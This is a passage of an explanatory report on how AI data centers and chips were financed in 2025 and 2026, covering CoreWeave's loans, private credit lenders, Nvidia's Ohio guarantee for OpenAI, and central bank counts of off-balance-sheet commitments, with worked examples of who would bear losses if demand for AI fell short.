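| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | 4.50 points | after about 5.5 years | two large customers rated below investment grade |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | 5.50 points | September 2031 | about three years on average |

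The May terms come from CoreWeave, and the August rate and due date come from The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). The August loan's interest rate was roughly 9.2% if SOFR was about 3.65%, the level at which the March loan's floating and fixed rates are equal.

Most of the increase from March to May probably reflects the difference in the customers' credit, since Meta is much less likely to default than a company rated below investment grade. The extra 2.25 points cost about $70 million a year in interest on $3.1 billion.

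The August loan introduced a different risk because the contracts behind it were about two years shorter than the loan. In earlier loans of this kind, the contracts lasted until the debt fell due. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) presents the change as evidence of lenders' confidence in long-term demand for chips, but the law firm advised CoreWeave. Lenders charged a full percentage point more than in May, or $26 million a year on $2.6 billion, which suggests they were more cautious. Some of the increase may reflect the general rise in the cost of AI debt over the summer.

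硅谷101 reports that rates on chip-backed loans across the wider market fell from 15% to 5.9%, but the lower figure may not be typical. It matches the rate CoreWeave paid with Meta as the customer, and few borrowers have a customer like that.

### Who the private lenders are

Banks arranged the March loan, but its anchor lender was the credit and insurance arm of the investment firm Blackstone. Such firms mostly lend other people's money, much of it from life insurers, which take in money years before they have to pay it out. A 50-year-old might pay an insurer $100,000 today for an income starting at 65. If the insurer promises a return of 4.5% and lends the money at 5.9%, it keeps the difference of $1,400 a year, before costs and any losses.

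Pension funds invest in private credit for similar reasons. Wealthy individuals often buy shares in business development companies, US funds that lend mainly to private businesses and pass most of their income to shareholders. Lichtenberg, citing the Federal Reserve, reports that life insurers, business development companies, high-yield bond funds and other private debt vehicles hold the riskier parts of data center developers' debt.

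硅谷101 gives two reasons why private firms such as Blue Owl, PIMCO and Blackstone came to finance so many data centers. The first is that annuity and pension money can stay invested for longer than bank deposits, which depositors can withdraw at any time. The second is a set of international rules known as Basel III, which require a bank to fund part of each risky loan with its shareholders' money. If the requirement is 10%, a $1 billion loan ties up $100 million that the bank could have used to support other lending.

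Banks still take part indirectly by lending to the private lenders. Suppose a fund owns $1 billion of chip loans, financed with $600 million from investors and $400 million from a bank. If the loans lose $200 million, the investors lose a third of their money and the bank loses nothing. The bank loses money only if losses exceed $600 million. Because of this protection, it usually needs to hold less capital than if it lent directly to the chip owners.

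An earlier Federal Reserve report put bank lending to all nonbank financial institutions at $2.3 trillion, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Stability Report Warns About Risks From Private Credit and Stablecoins*. That figure covers many kinds of borrower, so it is of little use for measuring chip loans. But the Fed includes private credit vehicles when it counts large banks' exposure to the AI industry.

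Some chip loans are also becoming easier to trade. *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026) says CoreWeave's May loan was the first of its kind that banks sold publicly to a broad group of investors, who can resell their parts of it. The public sale helped CoreWeave reach more lenders, and strong demand cut the margin by half a point during the sale. Because investors can resell the loan, it will have a market price, which can fall well before any borrower misses a payment.

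### Why investors could not get their money out

Private loans are slow to sell, so many of the funds that hold them limit how much investors can withdraw. A common limit is 5% of the fund each quarter. If investors in a $1 billion fund ask to withdraw $400 million, they share $50 million and have to ask again later for the rest.

That happened on a large scale in the first half of 2026. 硅谷101 reports that investors in one Blue Owl fund asked to withdraw 40% of their money in two consecutive quarters, and that the fund paid less than 15%. 硅谷101 infers that about one investor in three was paid, which would be right if the fund returned nearly 15% of its assets. But the 15% could instead be a share of the requests, since a fund applying the common 5% limit would have paid 12.5% of what investors requested. Blue Owl's share price fell from $24 to $9.

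Loans to software companies, rather than data centers, caused the rush. They made up more than 60% of the fund's loans, and investors feared that the software companies' customers would use AI to write their own programs instead of paying for subscriptions. The problem could spread quickly between lenders because they share many borrowers. 硅谷101 cites a finding by the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, that 60% of private lending to such software companies went to businesses with seven or more lenders, up from less than 10% ten years earlier.

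Withdrawal limits were still in use in the autumn. Prices of business development companies had fallen, and investors were taking out more than they put in, according to 樊's summary of the Fed's November report. The limits protect borrowers and the remaining investors because the fund doesn't have to sell its loans at low prices to repay everyone who wants to leave at once. But a fund that pays out more than it takes in has less money for new data centers. Chip borrowers will then depend more on insurers, whose customers usually pay a penalty for withdrawing early.

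A fund that lends to both software companies and data centers has a partial hedge. If AI replaces a lot of software, the fund's software loans may do badly while demand for chips stays high. If AI disappoints, demand for chips could fall while the software loans hold up. The hedge would fail if investors demanded their money back from all private credit funds at once.

### How long chips stay useful

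CoreWeave said its May loan, which has a term of about 5.5 years, was designed to match the useful life of the chips. That term is within the four to six years Moody's gives for the chips' life, but longer than Capacity's three to five. Companies' accounting estimates for servers also differ. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

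The choice of accounting life has a large effect on reported profit. In the $100 million example, spreading the cost of the chips over six years gives an expense of $16.7 million a year, and the vehicle makes a profit of $6.1 million in the first year after interest. Over three years, the annual expense is $33.3 million and the vehicle reports a first-year loss of $10.5 million. Its cash is the same in both cases. Because the accounting life is the owner's estimate, lenders need to know what someone else would pay to rent or buy the chips.

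In the table, the example's $80 million loan follows the pattern of CoreWeave's August loan, with five years of debt and three years of contracts. In the first estimate, the chips' value falls evenly to zero over six years, and in the second it falls by 40% each year.

| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips' value, even decline | Chips' value, fast decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $80 million | $100 million | $100 million |
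| 1 | $64 million | $83 million | $60 million |
| 2 | $48 million | $67 million | $36 million |
| 3, when the contracts end | $32 million | $50 million | $22 million |
| 4 | $16 million | $33 million | $13 million |
| 5 | nothing | $17 million | $8 million |

With the fast decline in chip values, the vehicle owes more than the chips are worth from the first year onward. This causes no trouble as long as the customer pays. When the contracts end, the vehicle still owes the lenders $32 million, and selling the chips would raise $10 million less than that.

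They may not need to sell. The vehicle owes $18.9 million in the fourth year and has $5 million of running costs, so it could cover both with about $24 million in rent from a new customer, almost a third less than the original $35 million. Lenders to such a borrower depend mainly on the rent that three-year-old chips can earn.

Those rents depend as much on newer chips as on the condition of the old ones. Suppose a new chip does four times as much work as an old one and rents for $6 an hour. Customers who can use either will pay no more than $1.50 an hour for the old chip. If the old chip costs 50 cents an hour to run, its owner still earns $1 an hour by keeping it on, even if it originally rented for $4. A chip can therefore stay useful for six years or more and still earn too little to repay its loan. When computing power is scarce, the old chip may rent for more than $1.50 because customers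 cannot get enough new ones.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in these deals, argues in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that its software keeps improving chips already in use and that many kinds of customer can take them over, which makes them easier to rent and finance. But it also promises that each new generation will deliver more computing and better economics. The larger those gains are, the less customers will pay for the previous generation.

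### Nvidia's promise about used chips

A chipmaker can take on some of this risk by guaranteeing a minimum value for used chips. Suppose Nvidia promises that the chips in the example will be worth at least $30 million after three years. If the borrower defaults at that point and the chips sell for $22 million, Nvidia pays $8 million and the lenders lose only $2 million instead of $10 million. With the guarantee, the lenders might accept 7% interest instead of 9%, saving the borrower $1.6 million in the first year.

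Chipmakers often guarantee the value of chips used as collateral so that AI companies can buy them, according to 樊's account of the Fed report. The Fed warns that companies giving these guarantees could lose much more in a downturn than the liabilities recorded on their balance sheets.

Nvidia is better placed than a bank to make this guarantee because it decides when the next generation of chips arrives. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* similarly argues that chips are difficult collateral because they lose value on a schedule only Nvidia controls. Under the guarantee, if a new Nvidia chip halves the price of the old ones, Nvidia gains sales but owes more to lenders whose borrowers have defaulted.

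On August 10, Nvidia announced a partnership with six Wall Street firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, that aims to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. Outside investors would provide the money, and Nvidia would support the value of the assets, 硅谷101 reports. The $500 billion is an investment target, so it can't be used to estimate how much Nvidia might have to pay.

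### What Nvidia agreed to in Ohio

The largest guarantee Nvidia has discussed would cover a building site rather than chips. In late July 2026 the company was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*. The talks also covered $350 billion of financing for the chips. OpenAI needed help because lenders had to judge whether a young company would pay rent for 20 years.

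On August 17, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion. SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia (2026) announced that it would also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion in the company some months earlier, according to Rooprai and Bautzer (2026).

The new cap is less than half the July figure, but it covers only the first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. Nvidia has an option to add the other 3.75. The cap works out to almost $25 billion per gigawatt. If the July figure covered all 8 gigawatts, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt, so Nvidia reduced its guarantee per gigawatt by only about a fifth. Extending the guarantee to the whole campus on the same terms would raise the cap to almost $200 billion.

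Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same rent and, if it finds none, try to sell (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). Nvidia then covers any remaining shortfall, much as Meta would at Hyperion. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, but that promise is worth little in the most likely case, where OpenAI has just failed to pay its rent.

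Dina says the guarantee covers the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia says it includes "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a residual value. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026), which cites the company's filing, also mentions lease and power payments. The guarantee therefore covers part of the rent, but only after a default.

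The guarantee takes effect in phases as the data centers open between 2028 and 2030, and the amount at risk falls as OpenAI pays its rent. The assets involved are buildings, land and power connections, which keep their value much longer than the chips in a chip guarantee. Nvidia's earlier guarantees of this kind for cloud companies totaled only $3.5 billion.

Nvidia could afford the full $105 billion at present. It held $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities at the end of July, and its gross profit for the quarter was about $72 billion. But the payment would probably come due when AI companies were short of money and buying fewer chips. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who made the deal, resigned in November, so new management will decide whether to use the option on the rest of the campus.

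### Is the money going in a circle?

Critics see the Ohio deal as a form of circular financing. In the simplest version, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but its cash has fallen by the cost of making the chips. It gains only if the customer later earns enough from others to make the investment worthwhile.

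In the Ohio deal, Nvidia's guarantee helps SB Energy borrow to build the campus, and OpenAI fills it with Nvidia chips, which the guarantee requires the site to use, with limited exceptions. Each generation of chips installed there could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day when news of the talks came out in July, as investors worried about circular financing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026).

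Nvidia rejects the description because OpenAI will pay the lease. It compares the guarantee to reserving parts from a supplier, since a shortage of buildings and power can limit chip sales as much as a shortage of memory. It also says that most of its customers secure their own sites and that another tenant could take over this one.

The reply is right that OpenAI is supposed to pay the rent. Nvidia pays nothing under the guarantee as long as OpenAI does, which makes this safer than giving a customer cash to buy chips. But the critics are concerned about where OpenAI will get the money. The chips are meeting real demand if the money comes from people and businesses that pay to use AI, but if it comes from new investors such as Amazon, chip sales depend on those investors continuing to fund OpenAI.

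Nvidia also argues that it could find another tenant, but this works only if OpenAI fails while other AI companies still need more space. Alphabet's right to sublet the buildings it guarantees has the same weakness.

The terms make commercial sense for Nvidia even with a high risk of default. At its current gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would earn $113 billion to $150 billion in gross profit from selling one generation of chips for the site, more than the guarantee could cost. This assumes that OpenAI pays for the chips before it defaults and that Nvidia could not have sold them to another buyer. Nvidia would record the sales years before it knew what the guarantee would cost, so its profits in the meantime could make the deal look better than it turns out to be.

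OpenAI also accounts for a large share of Nvidia's expected business. Nvidia estimates that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments could be worth roughly $600 billion through 2030 if the Ohio guarantee covers the whole campus. Spread evenly from August 2026 through 2030, that is about $137 billion a year, or more than a third of Nvidia's annual sales at the rate of its latest reported quarter. If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia could therefore lose a very large customer in the same year that it had to pay for that customer's buildings.

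## Who would lose money if demand for AI fell short

If AI earns less than data center builders expect, the losses will fall first on the companies that promised to pay for the data centers. Many of these promises do not yet count as debt. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve published its first detailed count of them and found more than $3 trillion at seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

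### What the $3 trillion includes

More than $1 trillion of the total is rent on leases that have not yet begun, according to Lichtenberg. The remaining $2 trillion or more consists of take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered, and residual value guarantees like the one Meta gave at Hyperion. The seven companies also owe ordinary debt, which had passed $800 billion by the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected it to do so only by the end of the year.

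The Fed warns that the commitments are "not directly comparable" with debt, because its figures count the most the companies could have to pay and do not discount future payments. Suppose a company will pay $1 billion a year in rent for 20 years and has guaranteed the value of another building, up to $10 billion. The Fed would count $20 billion for the lease and $10 billion for the guarantee. But at a discount rate of 6%, the rent is worth about $11.5 billion today. If the guarantee has a one in ten chance of costing $5 billion, its expected cost is $0.5 billion. The two commitments therefore cost the company about $12 billion rather than $30 billion, and most of that pays for the use of a building.

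Companies report debt without the future interest. A $10 billion bond that pays 6% for 20 years appears in the accounts as $10 billion, although the company will also pay $12 billion of interest. If the bond were counted like a lease, it would appear as $22 billion. Comparing $3 trillion of commitments with $800 billion of debt therefore overstates the relative size of the commitments.

The total may also count some money twice. If Oracle orders chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders parts to make them, the total could include both orders, even though Nvidia can pay its suppliers with Oracle's money.

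However, the count was already out of date when the Fed published it, because its figures stop at the end of June. Amazon's commitments grew by about $234 billion over the summer, according to its own total, which includes debt and interest. In August, Nvidia promised up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio campus.

### How others count the same promises

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives a higher figure, just over $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), the Bank adds existing debt to leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, and presents the total as a measure of possible obligations, not losses. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) lists the six companies included in the total: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and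 SpaceX.

The Fed's three figures add up to at least $3.8 trillion, close to the Bank's total. Five companies appear in both counts, so the two central banks are largely counting the same contracts, and neither total independently confirms the other.

*Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) finds that companies are paying for a rising share of AI investment with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) calls the off-balance-sheet financing "shadow borrowing", according to 硅谷101, which made its own count from the filings of five hyperscalers. BIS economists have studied how these arrangements work and how trouble could spread from them.

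| Count | Companies | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | seven, including Nvidia and Broadcom | leases not yet begun, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees, but not debt | more than $3 trillion |
| Bank of England | six, including SpaceX | debt and all of these commitments | just over $4 trillion |
| 硅谷101 | five | debt, leases not yet begun, purchases and construction | $2.13 trillion |

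硅谷101's $2.13 trillion total includes $446 billion of debt that the companies already report and $831 billion of rent on leases. The article's headline figure is lower, at $1.65 trillion of hidden debt. The difference may be mostly the reported debt, since subtracting it from the total leaves about $1.68 trillion.

A fourth count, the largest so far, comes from a research note cited in 中财网's *AI算力金融化加速* (2026), which found $5.3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at ten technology companies. Only about $2.7 trillion of that directly supports computing projects, and the note estimates that this support could help other companies borrow nearly $1 trillion. The $1 trillion estimate is the most useful for lenders because it is closer to the amount of debt that depends on a large company honoring its commitments.

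### Who takes the first loss in each deal

The totals include both rent, which a company owes on a finished building even in a good year, and guarantees, which it pays only if something else goes wrong. The table lists the main deals of 2025 and 2026 by the order in which people would lose money.

| Deal | First loss | Who promises what to whom | Who is left if the promise fails |
|---|---|---|---|
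| Bonds of Meta, Alphabet and Amazon | the company's shareholders | the company promises bondholders interest and repayment | bondholders, who have no collateral |
| Amazon's hardware loans | Amazon's shareholders | Amazon promises lenders repayment | lenders, who can take the hardware |
| Hyperion and El Paso | Meta's shareholders | Meta promises each venture rent, and any shortfall in the campus's value if it leaves | Blue Owl or BlackRock funds, then noteholders |
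| CleanSpark's Georgia site | CleanSpark's shareholders | Meta promises CleanSpark 20 years of rent once the building works | noteholders, who have collateral |
| CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan | CoreWeave's shareholders | Meta promises to pay for the use of the chips | lenders, who can take the chips |
| Alphabet's rent guarantees | the tenant's shareholders | Alphabet promises landlords the rent if the tenant does not pay | the landlord, then its lenders |
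| OpenAI's Ohio campus | OpenAI's shareholders | Nvidia promises SB Energy up to $105 billion if OpenAI defaults | SB Energy's owners, then its lenders |

Meta appears in more rows of the table than any other company. Its bondholders, the noteholders of two campuses, CleanSpark's lenders and CoreWeave's lenders all depend on Meta's advertising business. An insurer that holds all four kinds of debt relies mostly on Meta for repayment, though it may think it has spread its money over several projects.

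### If a strong tenant stays but earns little

In the mildest case, Meta keeps renting Hyperion and pays everything it owes, but the AI services it runs there bring in less than they cost. If chips make up 60% of the cost of a complete data center, Meta would put about $40 billion of them into the $27 billion campus. Spread over a five-year life, they would cost about $8 billion a year. Rent of $3.1 billion would bring the yearly cost to about $11 billion before electricity and staff.

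If the campus earns $6 billion a year after running costs, Meta loses about $5 billion a year, or $3.8 billion after tax. Nobody misses a payment, so Beignet's noteholders receive their interest on time and Meta's shareholders bear the loss. If investors expected the shortfall to last and still valued Meta at about 22 times its yearly profit, the company's value would fall by roughly $84 billion. That is three times what the buildings cost, though only about 5% of what Meta was worth at the end of November.

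Bondholders can lose money in this case too, but only on paper unless they sell. Weak returns would probably lead rating agencies to lower Meta's rating and investors to demand a higher yield. A one-percentage-point rise in yield would lower the price of the notes due in 2065 by about 13%.

CleanSpark's lenders are also fairly safe in this scenario, once the building is finished. CleanSpark will owe about $1.7 billion when its notes fall due in 2031. Even if it had to refinance at 11%, it could repay the new loan over the last 16 years of the lease for about $230 million a year, well below the $330 million of annual rent. CleanSpark's shareholders would earn less, but its lenders would still be relying on a tenant that can pay.

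### If a strong tenant leaves when its lease ends

A tenant can leave early only where its lease is short. Meta has committed to CleanSpark for 20 years, but it can first leave El Paso in about 2032 and Hyperion in 2033. If the guaranteed values decline roughly in line with the debt, they might by then be near $11 billion for El Paso and $24 billion for Hyperion. If Meta left both campuses when each was worth half its guaranteed value, it would owe about $17.5 billion. That is half of what it spent on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, so Meta could pay it, and its shareholders would bear the loss.

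How much the outside owners and the noteholders get back then depends on the valuation. Beignet would still owe about $24 billion in 2033, as much as the value Meta has guaranteed. If Meta's payment and the sale together brought in exactly $24 billion, and all of it went to Beignet's debt, the noteholders would be repaid in full, but the Blue Owl funds would get nothing back for the $2.5 billion they invested. If the campus instead sold for $3 billion less than the valuers had estimated, the noteholders would lose that $3 billion, or about an eighth of what Beignet owed them.

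The lenders behind CoreWeave's August loan have less protection, because CoreWeave's customer contracts end about two years before the loan does and no large company has promised to cover a shortfall in the chips' value. In the earlier example, a fast decline in chip prices left lenders about $10 million short on an $80 million loan. The same pattern would leave lenders about $340 million short on CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan if every customer left, no new ones came and CoreWeave had no other money to repay it. The lenders charged $26 million a year more than they would have at the May loan's rate, which would compensate them for the risk of such a loss only if the loss were fairly unlikely.

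### If a weak tenant defaults

A default by a young cloud company or AI laboratory would directly test the guarantees. *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (徐, 2026) describes one such arrangement. TeraWulf builds data centers and rents them to the cloud company Fluidstack, while Alphabet guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent and owns shares in TeraWulf.

Lenders face much more risk when a guarantee covers only part of the rent. In the earlier example of a $2 billion data center, the tenant paid $250 million a year and the developer owed its lenders $214 million a year. If Alphabet had guaranteed 80% of the rent, it would pay $200 million a year if the tenant defaulted, leaving the developer $14 million short every year. A developer with other income could cover the shortfall, but one with a single building might default on its debt even though Alphabet had paid everything it guaranteed. Alphabet would also lose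 money on any shares it held in the developer.

If OpenAI defaulted at the Ohio campus and SB Energy was still $120 billion short after looking for another tenant and a buyer, Nvidia would pay $105 billion. The remaining $15 billion would fall first on SB Energy's owners and then on its lenders. Nvidia would also lose money on its $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy, and it would lose one of its largest customers.

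Some companies would lose money if a customer failed, even if they had guaranteed nothing. 徐 reports that Anthropic has committed to spending more than $100 billion with Amazon Web Services over ten years. That is about $10 billion a year, compared with the cloud unit's current annual sales of $184 billion. If Anthropic could not pay, Amazon would lose those sales, its stake in Anthropic would probably lose some of its value, and it would still owe money for the chips it had bought to serve Anthropic.

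The three scenarios would probably happen together, because a fall in demand that bankrupts a young cloud company would also reduce Meta's earnings at Hyperion and the rent a new tenant would pay for an empty building.

### What lenders pay to insure against default

Credit default swap prices, which change daily, give another indication of these risks. A swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, measured in basis points, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults.

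At the end of November, five-year credit default swaps on CoreWeave cost more than 1,300 basis points, according to 财新网's *影子银行2.0？* (2026), so protecting $10 million of its debt cost more than $1.3 million a year. Some of its unsecured bonds yielded almost 18%, up from 15% in October. Swaps on Oracle cost about 203 basis points in August, or $203,000 a year for the same amount of debt. 硅谷101 describes this as the highest price since 2008. It rose sharply again in October.

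A swap's price implies a chance of default. If lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar, the swap's seller loses 60 cents, so a fair yearly fee is 0.6 times the yearly chance of default. A 13% fee therefore implies a yearly chance of about 22%, or about 70% over five years if the yearly chance stays constant. Caixin (财新网) similarly puts the five-year chance at more than 60%. The same calculation with Oracle's August price gives about 16% over five years.

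These percentages overstate what investors expect, because sellers of protection charge for taking risk as well as for their average losses. Banks that have lent heavily to one company may also raise the price by buying swaps to reduce their exposure. People in the industry told 硅谷101 that Oracle's price reflected a normal reassessment of a company that had changed its business, not a sign of danger. That explanation is reasonable for a price near 200 but would be hard to defend at 1,300.

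CoreWeave's bonds yield three times what it pays on the $8.5 billion loan backed by Meta's contract. Lenders to the project vehicle rely on Meta for repayment, while unsecured bondholders have a claim only on whatever CoreWeave has left. The lenders still depend partly on CoreWeave, because Meta pays for working computers and CoreWeave keeps them running. If CoreWeave failed, the lenders would need another operator quickly.

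### Who holds the debt in the end

High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles hold the riskier parts of the developers' debt and could lose money if the boom reversed. Pension funds and ordinary mutual funds could also lose money, EconoTimes reports. How much the savers behind these institutions would lose depends on the type of fund.

A life insurer's capital absorbs losses before its customers do. For example, an insurer with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital might hold $5 billion of AI debt. If that debt lost 20% of its value, the insurer would lose $1 billion, an eighth of its capital. Its customers would still get their annuities, but a few losses of that size would leave little capital to protect them. According to 樊, the Fed found that leverage at the largest life insurers was already high by historical standards.

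Mutual funds have no such buffer. By early November, AI infrastructure had accounted for 20% of the year's high-yield bond sales, up from 5% in 2025, according to Blake Huynh of Wellington Management, cited by 徐. A high-yield fund with a tenth of its money in AI infrastructure bonds would lose 3% if those bonds fell by 30%. Someone with $50,000 in the fund would lose $1,500 immediately.

Pension losses can fall on employers or workers. An employer that has promised a fixed pension must normally make up the fund's losses, and retired workers are affected only if the employer fails too. If workers instead save into their own accounts, their balances fall with the market, which matters most to those about to retire.

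Savers probably have more to lose through shares than through any of this debt. In one week of November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy US stock index, lost more than $4 trillion in market value, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than three times the $1.1 trillion of public debt for advanced computing outstanding in October. Share prices then partly recovered, and the Bank of England saw little damage in other markets.

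The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the AI industry. This covers large technology companies, data center developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and electricity companies, so the loans range from very safe to quite risky. The total is not a forecast of losses, but a 3% loss would be about $30 billion. The Fed considers the banking system sound, with capital near record levels, and includes these exposures in its yearly test of how large banks would cope with a severe recession.

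Banks could also lose money indirectly, through their loans to private credit funds, because a bank may not know what a fund's borrowers depend on. International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026) reports that creditors are asking for clearer information about who is funding whom.

### Why the missing information matters

Barr centered his warning about AI debt on opacity in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (Barr, 2026), which he gave on November 16. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because investors cannot easily find out where the risk is.

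Suppose five developers have each sold $2 billion of bonds, and a tenant's failure will wipe out half the value of one developer's bonds, a loss of $1 billion. Investors who know which developer is affected will sell only its bonds, but others may mark down the bonds of all five. If all the bonds fall by 20%, bondholders will have lost $2 billion on paper, twice the true loss, and the four sound developers will no longer be able to borrow at a reasonable rate.

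Investors do not know many details of the 2025 and 2026 deals, including which tenants' rent Alphabet guarantees and how much Meta guarantees at Hyperion each year. Companies could remove much of the danger this creates by disclosing more, at little cost compared with the sums involved.

Losses could also spread because the same firms invest in, buy from and sell to one another. 徐 reports that Tobias Adrian, a special adviser to the head of the International Monetary Fund, has warned that lower profits at one AI company could quickly affect many others. The Bank of England says that after a severe fall in share prices, international investors might have to sell other assets, including government bonds. Hedge funds might be among those sellers because they have borrowed heavily. The Fed found that their borrowing was the highest since its data began in 2013.

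Many professional investors share the concern. In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 20 of 23 market contacts named AI among the main threats to financial stability, compared with 10 of 20 in the spring. The survey was small, though, and besides debt, the contacts mentioned cyberattacks and a possible fall in share prices, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

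### Why the largest companies can absorb a lot

The best argument against alarm is that the largest companies earn so much. By Brill's figures, hyperscalers have added $365 billion of debt since the end of 2024, or about $1.13 for every extra dollar of yearly earnings (EBITDA). Even if half of those extra earnings disappeared, the new debt would be less than 2.3 times the remaining half.

But Brill's figures leave out the leases. The seven companies in the Fed's count owe more than $1 trillion of rent on leases that have not yet begun. If that rent followed the same 20-year pattern as the earlier example, its present value would be close to $600 billion, more than the entire increase in hyperscalers' debt. The argument is convincing for Alphabet's or Amazon's ability to pay its bondholders, but it applies much less to a developer with one unfinished building.

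The Fed also thinks the large companies may absorb losses from the weaker ones. This would protect a developer's lenders, which is why many of them agreed to lend. The total loss would be the same, but it would fall on shareholders of Meta, Alphabet or Nvidia, who cannot see most of it on a balance sheet until it happens.

In January, BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged in *Financing the AI boom* that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", provided that AI companies met high expectations for their earnings. They noted that share prices implied far more optimism than debt prices did. Most of the borrowing described here came after their study, so the study is weaker evidence about the risks in December.

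Central bank officials anticipated the borrowing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published that December, cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected outside investors to supply about half of that, mostly as debt. A month earlier, Fed governor Philip Jefferson had said that if opinion about AI changed, losses could be larger the more the industry had borrowed, according to Treasury Today. Neither central bank has a full estimate of the losses yet. Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November 2026 that the Fed's staff had begun to model several outcomes for AI, including a disappointing one. The Bank of England will not publish the full results of its exercise on private markets until the second quarter of 2027.

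Interest rates could cause trouble even if demand for AI holds up. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, told Goldman Sachs that if rates stayed at their present level or rose for more than one or two quarters, AI might be the first part of the economy to run into difficulty, 徐 reports. Companies that must refinance soon are most at risk. Alphabet, which has notes due in 2126, is in a much better position than CoreWeave.

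### The comparison with telecoms around 2000

The Fed compares the building of data centers with the expansion of telephone and internet networks in the late 1990s, when companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. Internet traffic grew, but the networks grew faster, and prices collapsed. Both companies went bankrupt in 2002, and investors lost money even though they had correctly expected internet use to grow.

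AI investment may soon grow faster than telecom investment did, according to the Fed. Suppliers are also supporting their customers in a similar way. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent telecom companies the money to buy their products and lost much of it when those customers failed. Nvidia's guarantees require it to pay only after a default, but it too could lose a customer and the money it risked on that customer at the same time.

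The comparison with the telecom crash is much weaker for the largest borrowers. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had profitable businesses before they built for AI, and until 2026 they paid for most of their data centers themselves. CoreWeave and small developers are more like the telecom companies that had only a new network to pay their debts with. A similar crash could therefore bankrupt many of the weaker companies while only reducing the hyperscalers' profits.

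After the telecom crash, other companies bought unused fiber cheaply and used it for decades. Data center buildings and their power connections could also stay useful for decades, but chips would not. Lenders who financed buildings therefore have a better chance of eventually recovering some of their money than lenders who financed chips, who would have to find a new customer within a few years.

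### The comparison with mortgages in 2008

Before 2008, banks packaged mortgages into securities and kept many of them off their balance sheets in separate vehicles. 财新网 argues that large technology companies now use the same method when they back weaker borrowers with promises that do not appear as debt. Financiers have also packaged data center leases into about $40 billion of securities, up from $1.3 billion in 2022, according to 硅谷101.

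The most important difference is how soon lenders can ask for their money back. The vehicles of 2007 owned mortgages that ran for decades but borrowed for only weeks or months at a time. When lenders refused to renew those loans, the vehicles had to sell assets or turn to the banks for help. Beignet's notes last until 2049, and their holders cannot demand early repayment just because they are worried. According to the research note in 中财网, there is also no danger of a run on the technology companies, which have large profits and do not depend on depositors.

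Parts of the AI industry have shorter-term funding. CleanSpark must refinance in 2031, when most of its debt will still be unpaid, and investors in private credit funds have already asked to withdraw more money than the funds would return. Limits on withdrawals slow a run, but developers could still go without new loans for several quarters.

The amount of AI debt is a less useful guide to the risk than who holds it and how they funded it. 中财网 puts AI debt so far at about $600 billion, or 2% of US economic output. The Fed counts $1.1 trillion of outstanding public debt, which would be nearly 4% of output, and $3 trillion of commitments, about 10%. But subprime mortgages were also a minority of American home loans. They did so much damage because banks with little capital held them, or had promised to support them, using money that others could withdraw at once. Large banks now have more capital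 and usually take losses only after other investors do. If AI disappoints, banks are less likely to fail than in 2008, and more of the loss should fall directly on shareholders, insurers and funds.
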